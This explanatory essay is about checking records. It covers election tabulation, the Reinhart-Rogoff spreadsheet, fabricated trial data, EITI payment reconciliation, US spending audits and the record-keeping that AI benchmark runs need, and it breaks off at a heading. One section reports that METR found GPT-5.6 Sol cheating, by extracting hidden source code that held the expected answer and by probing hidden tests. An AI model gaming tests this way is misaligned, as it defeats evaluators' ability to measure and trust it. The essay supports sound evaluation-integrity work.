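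Citizen groups usually have no right to open ballot boxes, but they can often watch officials count. In a parallel vote tabulation, observers at a random sample of polling stations record the official result on the spot and send it to their own headquarters. The group uses these figures to estimate the national result and compares its estimate with the result the election authority announces. The observers watch the voting and the count all day and judge whether the station's figures deserve trust. They do not count the ballots themselves, as Brothers, Brown and colleagues (2023) stress in *Process and Results Verification for Transparency*, a guide for the National Democratic Institute in Washington. If the counting was sound but the announced result lies well outside the estimated range, someone probably changed the numbers after they left the polling stations.

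This happened in the country of Georgia in 2003. Officials announced that the ruling party had come first in the parliamentary election, but a local group's tabulation showed that the opposition had won. The protests that followed led to a peaceful change of power.

In August 2022 the Kenyan group ELOG sent observers to 1,000 randomly selected polling stations. They arrived at 5:30 a.m., stayed until officials had posted the presidential result, and reported it in coded text messages. ELOG (2022) received usable reports from 990 stations and published these estimates beside the official figures:

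| Candidate | ELOG's estimate | Range | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruto | 50.7% ± 2.1 | 48.6% to 52.8% | 50.49% |
| Odinga | 48.7% ± 2.1 | 46.6% to 50.8% | 48.85% |

The official figures were close to the middle of each range, and ELOG said its projections corroborated them. The projections did rule out a large fraud in the addition. But the two ranges overlap, so the sample alone could not show that Ruto had beaten Odinga, or that he had won more than half of the votes and avoided a second round. Moving about 116,600 votes, or 0.8% of the valid votes, from Odinga to Ruto would have turned a tie into the official result. That shift is well within ELOG's margin of error.

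The margin seems wide for a sample of roughly 300,000 ballots, but neighbours tend to vote alike, so an observer learns much less from 310 ballots at one station than from 310 ballots at 310 stations. If ELOG had drawn the same number of ballots individually from all over Kenya, the margin would have been about 0.2 points. To get the margin below Ruto's surplus over 50%, ELOG would have needed observers at about 13,000 stations. The public forms from more than 46,000 stations were better suited to such a close race, though adding them up took much longer.

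Missing reports can do more damage than a small sample. They are most likely in remote or violent areas, where people may vote differently from the rest of the country. Brothers and colleagues therefore tell groups to aim for reports from essentially every station in the sample, and not to replace a difficult station with a convenient one. They also advise against sizing the sample as a percentage of all stations. Most groups use between 500 and 1,500 stations. In 2004, Indonesian observers used 1,500 to cover a country with about 500,000.

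ELOG's observers also collected information that no results file contains. Agents of Odinga's coalition were present and signed the result at 92.3% of the sampled stations, and agents of Ruto's party did so at 92.0%. Officials posted a copy of the form outside 94.8% of the stations, up from 86.5% in 2017. These figures make it more credible that the forms reflected the ballots, but an observer watching from across the room can still miss a misread ballot.

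### Looking for fraud in the numbers alone

Some analysts try to detect fraud without the originals by looking for patterns in the published results that honest counting would be unlikely to produce.

One method checks how often each last digit appears. If a candidate's vote counts at polling stations vary widely over the hundreds, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear at the end about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid repeating digits, so an uneven distribution may suggest that someone made the results up.

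The assumption that all last digits are equally likely fails when the counts are small. George Wajackoyah received 61,969 votes in Kenya, or about 1.3 per polling station. Most of his station results must have ended in 0, 1 or 2, so a last-digit test would have flagged them as suspicious even if every official had been honest.

According to Benford's law, in many collections of numbers that range from tens to millions, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. But election offices often draw precincts of similar size. If every precinct has about 600 voters and a candidate gets between 50% and 80% of them, the candidate's precinct totals will be between about 300 and 480, so none will start with a 1 even if the count is accurate.

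Other tests use turnout. Stuffing a box with ballots for one candidate raises both the turnout and that candidate's share, so analysts look for stations where both are unusually high. But the same pattern can appear in a popular candidate's home region when enthusiastic supporters turn out in large numbers. Analysts also look for too many results at round percentages, since an official ordered to deliver 80% may choose counts that produce that figure. But very small stations produce round percentages by chance, since one with 20 voters can only report multiples of 5%.

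Even a test whose assumptions hold will produce false alarms. An analyst who applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to each of Kenya's 290 constituencies should expect 14 or 15 alarms in an honest election. Suppose that 10 districts out of 1,000 have false results and that the same test detects half of them. It will flag five of these and about 50 districts with true results, so roughly nine in ten alarms will be wrong.

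The tests also miss simple frauds. At Station 5, the cheat moved 30 votes from Baker to Adams, which changed Adams's result from 205 to 235 and Baker's from 206 to 176 but left both last digits the same. Anyone who moves votes in multiples of ten can falsify every station in a country without changing a single last digit.

Digit patterns are more convincing when there is a valid comparison group. In the Ugandan experiment, polling officials were randomly chosen to receive a warning letter, so the researchers could compare the digits in tallies from officials who did and did not receive one, without assuming what honest numbers look like. An ordinary election has no such control group.

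An unusual pattern can still be a good reason to recount a station if auditors have time. These recounts should not replace a random sample, because the 95% chance of finding a false record after 299 draws depends on drawing the records at random.

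## What individual records have revealed in research and public finance

A losing candidate can ask a court to open a ballot box, but someone who doubts a figure in an economics paper or a medical trial usually has to ask the authors for their data.

### A spreadsheet on debt and growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They grouped each country's years by government debt as a share of GDP (annual economic output) and reported the average growth in each group. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when it was above 90%. Supporters of spending cuts cited the paper widely. It was the only evidence on high debt and growth in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's proposed budget for 2013.

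Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's averages. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online but had not said exactly which series, years and methods their paper used, and the three researchers could not reproduce the published numbers. In April 2013 they asked for the working spreadsheet, and Reinhart and Rogoff sent it.

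A formula in the spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Finally, they gave every country the same weight, whether it had spent one year above the 90% line or 19. These are the ten countries that ever crossed the line:

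| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth | Years used in 2010 | Growth used in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | 0 | – |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | 0 | – |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | 0 | – |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | 1 | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 19 | 2.4% |
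| United States | 4 | −2.0% | 4 | −2.0% |

Anyone can recalculate the average from this table. The seven figures in the last column average −0.1%. Including all ten countries and weighting each by its number of years above the threshold gives an average of 2.2%.

Herndon and colleagues also worked out how much each decision mattered by starting from the full data and applying the decisions separately and together:

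| Applied to the full data | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% |
| Omitted countries | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Omitted countries and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Omitted countries and equal weight | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weight | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Each decision alone lowers average growth by 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2. Most of the drop comes from both excluding years and weighting countries equally, because of New Zealand. Its economy grew by 7.7% in 1946, 11.9% in 1947 and 10.8% in 1949, and shrank by 9.9% in 1948. Without those four years, its only year above the line was 1951, when it shrank by 7.6% (miscopied into the summary sheet as 7.9%). Under equal weights, that one year counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

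The row error became famous, but correcting it alone would have raised the average only from 0.0% to 0.3%. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90%, and the excluded years had already removed Australia and Canada from the top group, so the formula removed only Belgium.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the row error on the night they received the critique. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they "adamantly" denied the other two charges. They said that historical data require constant judgements about conflicting sources, and that they had also left out 1960s Spain, whose low debt and growth of more than 6% a year would have strengthened their result. On the weights, they quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no obvious advantage in their critics' method. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 consecutive British years may not deserve 19 times the weight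 of one year in New Zealand, since neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. But they object that the 2010 paper never justified its choice of weights.

Reinhart and Rogoff also said that they had always relied on medians, which one extreme year affects much less than averages. Their *Errata* (2013) recalculates both measures using two different sources for New Zealand's growth. With one source, average growth at debts above 90% of GDP is 2.0% and median growth is 2.5%. With the other, the average is 1.0% and the median is 1.9%. Median growth at debts between 60% and 90% is 2.9%, so the gap between the medians is either 0.4 points or a full point. Herndon and colleagues cite only the smaller gap, but the larger one is about what Reinhart and Rogoff had claimed for medians in 2010.

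The recomputation therefore refuted the −0.1% figure but not the milder claim that growth is somewhat lower when debt is high. It also could not show whether debt slows growth or recessions raise debt, which both sides recognise as a separate problem.

### Medical trials with repeated patients

Recomputing the averages would not expose a researcher who invented patients and averaged their data correctly. But inventing hundreds of believable patients is hard, and people who try it often leave signs of fabrication in the individual records.

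The anaesthetist John Carlisle looked for such traces in 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. For 153 of them he could examine the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with the measurements for each patient. The BMJ's *Time to assume that health research is fraudulent until proven otherwise?* (2021) reports his results for all the trials and for those 153, and subtraction gives the rest. Carlisle used "zombie" for a trial with so many false data that the whole study was worthless:

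| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data examined | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient data | 373 | 6 (1.6%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

If false data had been equally common in both groups, about 163 of the 373 trials would have contained some, and Carlisle would have missed all but six. But the groups differed. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, explain that from March 2019 the journal routinely requested patient data for trials from the countries that submitted the most, and for any trial it had provisionally accepted. They think the focus on those countries probably led the journal to find more false data. The 44% is therefore not an estimate for all anaesthesia trials or for medicine as a whole, and the choice of trials may explain part of the gap between 44% and 1.6%.

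Access to patient data almost certainly explains part of the difference in how often Carlisle found serious problems. Bramley and colleagues used his assessments to study 209 of the later submissions. Of these, 35 had flaws that would have required retraction if the journal had published them. All 35 were among the 138 trials with patient data, and none were among the other 71. In 33 of them, the flaws included false data, such as repeated patients or impossible values. A standard checklist for judging trial quality did not single them out, rating only 12 of the 35 as having a high risk of bias and two as having a low risk.

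Carlisle's classification was partly subjective, and Bramley and colleagues did not recheck it. They published their code but no data, so outsiders cannot examine the rows that led Carlisle to reject a trial. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how an editor at the journal later requested anonymised patient data and code for every randomised trial that went to peer review, for nine months from June 2023. This removed the selection by country, though authors could still refuse.

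Individual patient records also changed the debate over ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people took against COVID-19. One of the largest early trials, by Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt, reported that the drug cut deaths by more than 90%. In its test of prevention, 2 of 100 people who took ivermectin caught the virus, compared with 10 of 100 who did not, and nothing in such figures looks impossible.

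Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, found the patient file from a trial of ivermectin for COVID-19 on a file-sharing site. The Guardian reported in July 2021 that he had guessed its password, 1234. Nick Brown, a data analyst, told the newspaper that at least 79 of the records were obvious copies of others. The site that had posted the study withdrew it that month. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, a later meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several trials), lists the trial under "potential fraud". The copies show that the file was unreliable, but they don't show who made them or why.

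Two patients can also have identical records by chance. Suppose a file gives each patient's age, sex and one blood value, which can combine in 4,000 equally likely ways. Any two patients then match with a probability of 1 in 4,000. A file of 400 patients has 79,800 possible pairs, so about 20 pairs should match by chance. Repeated blocks of rows are much less likely to occur by chance. The probability that two neighbouring rows match another two neighbouring rows in the same order is 1 in 16 million, so the expected number of such matches in the whole file is about 0.005. A block of ten or more repeated rows is practically impossible unless someone copied it, by accident or on purpose.

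### Should every trial have to show its patients?

A meta-analysis is a total whose entries are whole trials, so one false trial can distort it. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes how one prominent review changed after it lost the Egyptian trial. The review team published a new calculation and said that the results had hardly changed. But according to the paper, the team had also added data from three other studies and removed a fourth without saying so. The two results therefore came from lists of trials that differed by more than the Egyptian trial.

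In a letter to *Nature Medicine*, Lawrence, Brown and three colleagues called for meta-analyses to exclude any trial whose patient data are not shared (Medical Xpress, 2021). They acknowledged that this would change a practice nearly everyone had accepted for decades (letter reprinted by Medical Brief). A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), argued that this older method should not be dismissed yet.

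Two recent reviews of drugs and devices for inducing labour show how much evidence can be lost when researchers require patient data and check it. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* found 18 suitable trials, obtained patient data from eight, and excluded three of those. In one of the three, the data for more than half of the patients were duplicated in identical strings of values. *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* obtained data from eight of 22 trials and also excluded three. Those three had 604 participants, almost as many as the 649 in the remaining five. The researchers wrote to the teams behind the excluded trials, but none explained the discrepancies.

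The checks found serious problems in both reviews, so the case for asking for patient data is strong. But the rule would also have excluded ten trials from one review and 14 from the other in which no one had found a fault. Of the ten, five no longer had the data available, one team never replied, and three stopped replying after agreeing to help. For the last, a British trials unit held the data, but the reviewers could not get permission to transfer them. Some of these trials may be false and others sound. A sensible compromise would be to report the pooled result both with all the trials and with only those whose patient data passed inspection. It would also require patient data for new trials, whose organisers can still plan for it.

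Privacy is the main objection to sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because a patient's age, hospital, admission date and rare diagnosis can together identify that patient, much as the results from a small precinct can reveal how someone voted. Patients in old trials may never have agreed to sharing, and blurring ages and dates can also hide the repetitions that investigators are looking for. The letter's claim that early planning and anonymisation would easily solve the problem is therefore too optimistic.

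Many medical data archives use controlled access instead. A researcher submits an analysis plan, signs an agreement not to identify anyone, and often works on a secure system that blocks downloads. This protects patients better than a public file and still lets someone outside the original team look for copied rows. But the archive decides who may see the data, and everyone else has to trust the people it approves.

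Even full access to individual records may not expose fabrication. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and contain no obvious anomalies. A forger who uses software to generate each row separately will not leave repeated blocks, so somebody has to visit the hospital and compare the spreadsheet with the patients' charts.

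### Two sets of books for one payment

The payer and the recipient of a payment normally each keep a record of it. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international organisation with more than 50 member countries, uses both records to check how much governments earn from oil, gas and mining. Companies report what they paid the government, and the government reports what it received.

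In each country a committee of officials, company representatives and civil society groups decides which payments to cover and how large a payment has to be to matter. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, collects figures from both sides and compares them. Where they differ, it asks for receipts and other documents. Suppose that a mining company and a government report these amounts, in millions of dollars:

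| Payment | Company | Government | What the administrator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | 40 | 40 | No difference |
| Profit tax | 25 | 15 | The treasury recorded a December payment of 10 in January |
| Licence fees | 3 | 0 | A regional office received the money but did not report it |
| Export duty | 12 | 7 | No document explains the difference |
| Total | 80 | 62 | |

Documents explain 13 million of the original gap of 18 million. The remaining 5 million could be theft, a lost receipt or a mistake in the company's accounts. The administrator compares the payments one by one so that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

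Tanzania's first EITI report, published in 2011, covered the year to June 2009. Mining and gas companies reported paying about 46 billion shillings (roughly $36 million) more than the government reported receiving. Parliament and the national auditor can use such a gap to identify which companies and agencies to question, although it does not prove that officials stole the money. They could not do this with a single national revenue figure.

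This procedure checks both sides' records for completeness, because a payment in one side's books should also appear in the other's. An official who pockets a payment and leaves it out of the government's accounts risks being exposed by the company's report. A crypto exchange's customer does a similar check when she looks for her own balance in its records, but here the administrator does not have to wait for someone to complain. The procedure fails if both sides leave out the same bribe. It also cannot detect a company that sold $100 million of ore, declared $60 million and paid the correct royalty on $60 million, because both sets of books will agree.

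Since 2019 the EITI has expected countries to make routine disclosure the default, with companies and government agencies publishing the figures through their own websites and reporting systems instead of supplying them once a year for a special report. The old reports often described payments about two years old, so they were of little use in debates over the current budget. They were also expensive to prepare, and the discrepancies they examined often came from differences in timing or classification. The European Union and Canada had already passed laws requiring many extractive companies to publish their payments to governments.

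Routine disclosure gives outsiders more recent records, but it may leave nobody responsible for requesting receipts. A journalist can find the 18 million gap in the example by comparing two websites, but explaining 13 million of it requires access to the treasury's files. Switching to routine disclosure therefore works best in countries where independent auditors already examine both sides' accounts, and is riskier where the annual comparison was the only serious check.

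### Tracing American spending to the files

The United States has published records of individual federal grants, loans and contracts on USAspending.gov since 2007. In its 2014 report *Data Transparency*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, tested whether the records were complete and correct.

To check whether the records were complete, the auditors could use the government's catalogue of assistance programmes, which lists programmes but not individual awards. They found that agencies had failed to report properly on about $619 billion of assistance for the 2012 financial year.

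The auditors also drew a random sample of awards and compared 21 fields in each record with the agencies' own files. They estimated that only 2% to 7% of the awards matched in every field.

That sounds as if nearly everything on the website was wrong, but the test was strict. If each field matches with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all 21 match is

$$q^{21}$$

With *q* = 0.83 this is 2%, and with *q* = 0.88 it is 7%, so the estimate is compatible with a website on which about five fields in six were correct. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. The recipient's name was the most reliable field, while the fields for the place where the work was done were among the least reliable. Errors in the place don't change the national total, but they make totals by state or congressional district unreliable.

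A 2014 law then required agencies to use common definitions and report more detail, and required auditors to keep testing the data. In 2017 the GAO found that agencies had left out 160 assistance programmes with estimated annual spending of $80.8 billion. It estimated that at most 1% of award records matched the agencies' sources in every field. This test covered a different set of fields than the earlier one, so the figure does not show that the records had become worse. The GAO's 2019 review found improvement, but most award records still had at least one mismatch.

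### Why errors can last longer than in elections

Omissions were easiest to find when there was a list of what the records should contain. Reinhart and Rogoff stated that their paper covered 20 countries from 1946 to 2009, so critics could see that five countries and several years were missing from the averages. The GAO could compare records against its catalogue of programmes. Omissions are harder to find in clinical trials. Public registers list most trials, including 93% of the submissions that Bramley and colleagues studied, but they don't list the patients who enrolled. An outsider would need the hospital's enrolment log to find out whether a team had dropped patients who did badly.

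Elections also have losers, who have an immediate reason to check the totals. In Kenya, Odinga's lawyers were in court within weeks. By contrast, Reinhart and Rogoff's averages stood for three years, even though they had shared their data with hundreds of researchers and a search in April 2013 found more than 500 works that mentioned their paper. The averages lasted that long because the working spreadsheet, unlike the historical data, was not public.

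Scientists gain little from checking a colleague's records and may make an enemy. Companies that have paid their taxes have little reason to care whether the treasury recorded the money. In most of these cases, someone checked the records because it was their job, as it was for Carlisle at the journal, the EITI's administrators and the GAO. Nobody had the job of checking the patient file from Egypt, and reviewers had already pooled the trial's results with those of other studies before a student tried the file's password.

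## What a record of one AI evaluation run must contain

AI evaluation records are easier to produce than patient records because software presents the questions, saves the answers and marks them. But developers and researchers often publish only the final score, and even a published record may lack details that an outsider needs to check the score.

### How a benchmark score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, such as exam questions or faults to repair in a computer program. In one run, evaluation software sends an item to an AI system and saves the response. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader may be code that compares the answer with a key, a set of tests for the repaired program, or a second AI model that judges the answer. A counting rule turns the grader's verdicts into a score, for example by dividing the number of successes by the number of runs.

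The choice of evaluation software can change the score a lot. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap came from the evaluation software.

### The fields

Someone who only wants to redo the sum needs the item, the attempt number, the verdict and a note of any error. The other two checks require more:

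| Field | What an outsider uses it for | Check that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier and version, attempt number | Finding missing, repeated or altered items | Completeness check |
| Exact model version and access route | Knowing which system answered, and reaching it again | Source check |
| Full prompt | Seeing the question as the system received it | Source check |
| Settings | Repeating the run under the same conditions | Source check |
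| Tools and agent software | Knowing what the system could do besides write text | Source check |
| Complete output or transcript | Judging whether the verdict is right | Source check |
| Grader version, instructions and verdict | Counting the successes and grading the output again | Recomputation and source check |
| Errors and retries | Applying the rule for crashed runs and finding discarded attempts | Recomputation and completeness check |
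| Time and cost | Recalculating average speed and cost, and seeing whether a run hit a limit | Recomputation of those averages |

The record must give the exact model version, because developers release several versions under a single name such as "GPT-4". It must also give the access route, because the same model can give different results through different companies' servers. Each item needs a hash of the question and its reference answer, because item numbers alone can mislead. Batzner and colleagues found that in one repeated test, all 1,000 item numbers matched the official records but none of the questions did.

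The prompt usually adds other text to the test item, such as instructions or worked examples. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore proposes a format that stores the original item separately from the full prompt the system received. However, publishing either one can spoil a test whose questions are secret.

An agent program lets a model work in steps, such as running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Batzner and colleagues list results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 77.8% with the agent program Claude Code and 42.2% with another, CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, at 51.1% against 42.2%. Someone who knew only the model's name and tried to reproduce the 77.8% could easily conclude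 that the figure was false.

Systems with equal scores can also differ in cost. On the CocoaBench benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two agent programs, but the evaluation cost $111 with one and $166 with the other.

### Six hundred runs and several scores

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a developer makes three runs of each. Of the 600 runs, 324 succeed, 216 fail and 60 crash before producing an answer. The score is 54% (324/600) if the developer counts crashes as failures, or 60% (324/540) if it drops the crashed runs. The arithmetic is correct either way, and readers can't tell from the announced score alone which rule the developer used.

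The developer could also calculate a success rate for each item from its completed runs and then average the 200 rates. The result depends on where the crashes happened. Suppose that they all fell on 30 difficult items, each of which crashed twice:

| Items | Completed runs | Successes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 that crashed twice | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| 170 that never crashed | 510 | 318 | 62.4% |

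The average over all 200 items is

$$\frac{30\times 0.200+170\times 0.624}{200}\approx 0.56$$

or 56%. Dropping the crashed runs leaves each difficult item with one run, while every other item has three, so the difficult items count for less. Averaging by item gives them equal weight, much as Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight. If all three runs of an item crashed, it would have no rate, and the rule would have to say what happens to it.

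Some benchmarks count an item as solved if any run succeeds. Given only the totals above, between 112 and 176 of the 200 items could have at least one success, so the score could be anywhere from 56% to 88%. An outsider would need the results of the individual runs to calculate the exact score.

The record of a crashed run needs the error message as well as the word "crashed", because the best way to treat a crash depends on its cause. If the evaluator's network failed, the crash is not evidence about the AI system, and repeating the run is fairest. If the system filled its own disk with useless files, the run should count as a failure.

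Repeating runs can also inflate the score. If the developer repeats the 60 crashed runs and 20% of them succeed, as in the other runs of those difficult items, the score is 336/600, or 56%. But the developer could instead repeat the 216 ordinary failures and keep any successes. If a quarter succeeded the second time, the score would rise from 54% to 63%, even with the crashes counted as failures. The published file would still have exactly one record for each of the 600 planned runs, so it would pass the completeness check. Outsiders could detect the problem only if the developer had also recorded the discarded attempts.

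### METR's three estimates

A counting rule can matter far more than in this example. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set contains more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time.

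GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model the group had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these runs:

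| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR has few very long tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

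$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success declines. Take *β* = 0.5 and suppose that the longest tasks take a person 16 hours. A system that succeeds on 45% of them has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 60% the horizon is 36 hours, and at 80% it is 256 hours. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a few changed verdicts on long tasks can push the estimate far beyond the length of any task in the test.

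Counting cheating as failure is probably the best of the three rules, because it measures how often the system does the work as asked. It may understate what the system can do, since a system that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Counting cheating as success credits the system for answers it got by cheating. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

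For outsiders to compare the rules for scoring cheating runs, each record would need the grader's original verdict, a separate label for cheating and the transcript that supports the label. If a file shows only "failed" for a cheating run, readers can recompute the 11.3-hour estimate but not the others, and they cannot dispute METR's judgement about what counts as cheating. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which may reveal that a correct-looking answer came from a leaked test.

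### A shared format for results

The Every Eval Ever project has a standard format for AI results and a public database of them. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources in 31 different formats. Batzner and colleagues divide the information about an evaluation into five blocks:

- The source block names whoever produced the result. It also says whether they developed the model, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
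- The model block identifies the model and the online service or local software that ran it.
- The configuration block holds settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the maximum length of its answer.
- The results block gives each score, its possible range, any estimate of uncertainty and whether higher is better.
- The optional instance-level block covers individual items, which go into a separate file.

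Each line of that file can hold a question, the reference answer, the system's response or full conversation, the score, the running time and any error. The main record can store the number of lines and a hash of the file, so readers can detect later changes. However, the same contributor normally supplies both the file and the main record. If the developer in the example had left out the 60 crashed runs, the file would have 540 lines, matching the count in the main record. The format has no top-level field for a manifest of planned runs, so an outsider would have to build one from the benchmark's list of items and the stated number of attempts.

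If a benchmark scores each item in two ways, the contributor should supply a separate line for each score. 200 items then produce 400 lines, so adding up the lines requires care.

Converters translate the logs of three widely used evaluation programs, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect, into the common format, but the translation can change a result. When the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numerical score for an item, it enters a zero and marks the answer as incorrect. If it converted the 60 crashed runs this way, outsiders would get 54% instead of the announced 60% and might wrongly accuse the developer of inflating the score.

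Validation software checks whether each new record has the required fields and the right data types, and warns about likely duplicates. It cannot detect a false score that is correctly formatted. It also accepts records with missing settings, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results.

Once the database accepts a record, nobody may change it. A contributor who finds an error adds a new record, and the old one stays with a link to its replacement. If the whole result was a mistake, the record gets a retraction notice but remains available, so people can still check analyses that used it. Batzner and colleagues say that no dispute over a contribution has yet tested these rules.

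### How much of it people fill in

Most records in the database contain little more than a model, a benchmark and a score. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors filled in each field, giving each of the 31 formats equal weight:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark data or source | 96% |
| Identifier of the scoring measure | 77% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
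| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

The average depends on how results are weighted. If every result has equal weight, the inference platform is known for only about 2% of them. One source, the research website alphaXiv, supplies 71% of all results, so it strongly affects the 2% figure but has little effect on the average.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure from the same database. They found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields they considered the minimum for repeating a test. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, this minimum was only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also included the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no record had either.

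In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records included an average of 16.6% of them.

These figures describe the database, which may lack details that are in the original papers. A paper might give the temperature in a footnote, where a program that copies scores from tables would miss it. Anyone checking thousands of results would still have to search every paper by hand for the missing details.

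### What Inspect saves automatically

Inspect, a free evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves much of this information by default. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log has fields for the model and its web address, the version of the test, the identifiers of the items, the number of attempts and any limits on time, length or cost. It also records the exact version of the evaluator's code and whether the evaluator had made changes that were not saved to the code's official history. If so, an outsider who downloads the published code would be running a different program.

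Inspect also records how the evaluator handled crashes. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first crash, so the developer in the example would have had to change this setting, and the log would show the change. The log would also list 600 planned runs and 540 that finished without an error, which is enough to calculate both 54% and 60%.

Scores can change after an evaluation if someone finds a mistake. UK AISI's *Log Files* gives the example of a fault in a grader model. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score, recalculates the total and records who made the change and why. But someone could alter the log file with another program and leave no such history. A hash published straight after the evaluation would expose the alteration.

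If an evaluation fails, Inspect saves the incomplete log. When the evaluator tries again, Inspect creates a second log and can reuse the runs that had already finished. Both logs carry the same task number, so outsiders can follow what happened, but only if the evaluator publishes both.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages for only the first few requests to a model and for any that caused errors. For several large providers, it also saves an ID for each request, except when it sends requests in batches. The provider could in principle use the ID to confirm that the request took place, but the ID is of little use to an outsider without the provider's help.

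Inspect's logs are therefore much better evidence than a typical entry in Every Eval Ever, but they cover only evaluations that use Inspect, and a single file can be several gigabytes. The two work best together, because Every Eval Ever's shared database makes results from different programs easy to find and compare, and a link to the full log would let people investigate the results they doubt.

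### When a rerun gives a different answer

A paper ballot has the same marks when officials count it again, but an AI system may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. If its chance of success on an item is *p*, two independent runs have the same verdict with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If a system solves each item with probability *p* = 0.6, two runs will give the same verdict on about 52% of items. A system that always solves the same 60% of items and never solves the rest also scores 60%, but all its verdicts stay the same in a rerun. Batzner and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why official and repeated runs of one benchmark agreed on about 92% of scores.

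The total varies less than the individual verdicts. If a system has a 60% chance on every item, its score over 600 runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{600}}=0.02$$

or two percentage points. The difference between two such evaluations has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a rerun that gives 56% is no evidence that the first score of 60% was false. A rerun that gives 40% almost certainly means that something differed, though it might be a setting and not the honesty of the developer.

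An outsider should recompute the score from the saved verdicts before trying a rerun, because a rerun may not reproduce the original answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, but small differences in hardware or software can still change an answer. A rerun may also be impossible, because developers withdraw old models.

Checking the source of a record is harder in an AI evaluation than in an election, because the closest thing to a paper ballot is the saved transcript, which the evaluator's own software created. If a dishonest evaluator invents transcripts, outsiders have no sealed ballots to check them against. The model provider's logs could expose the invention, but a developer testing its own model is usually also the provider and so holds those logs.

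### When the grader is wrong

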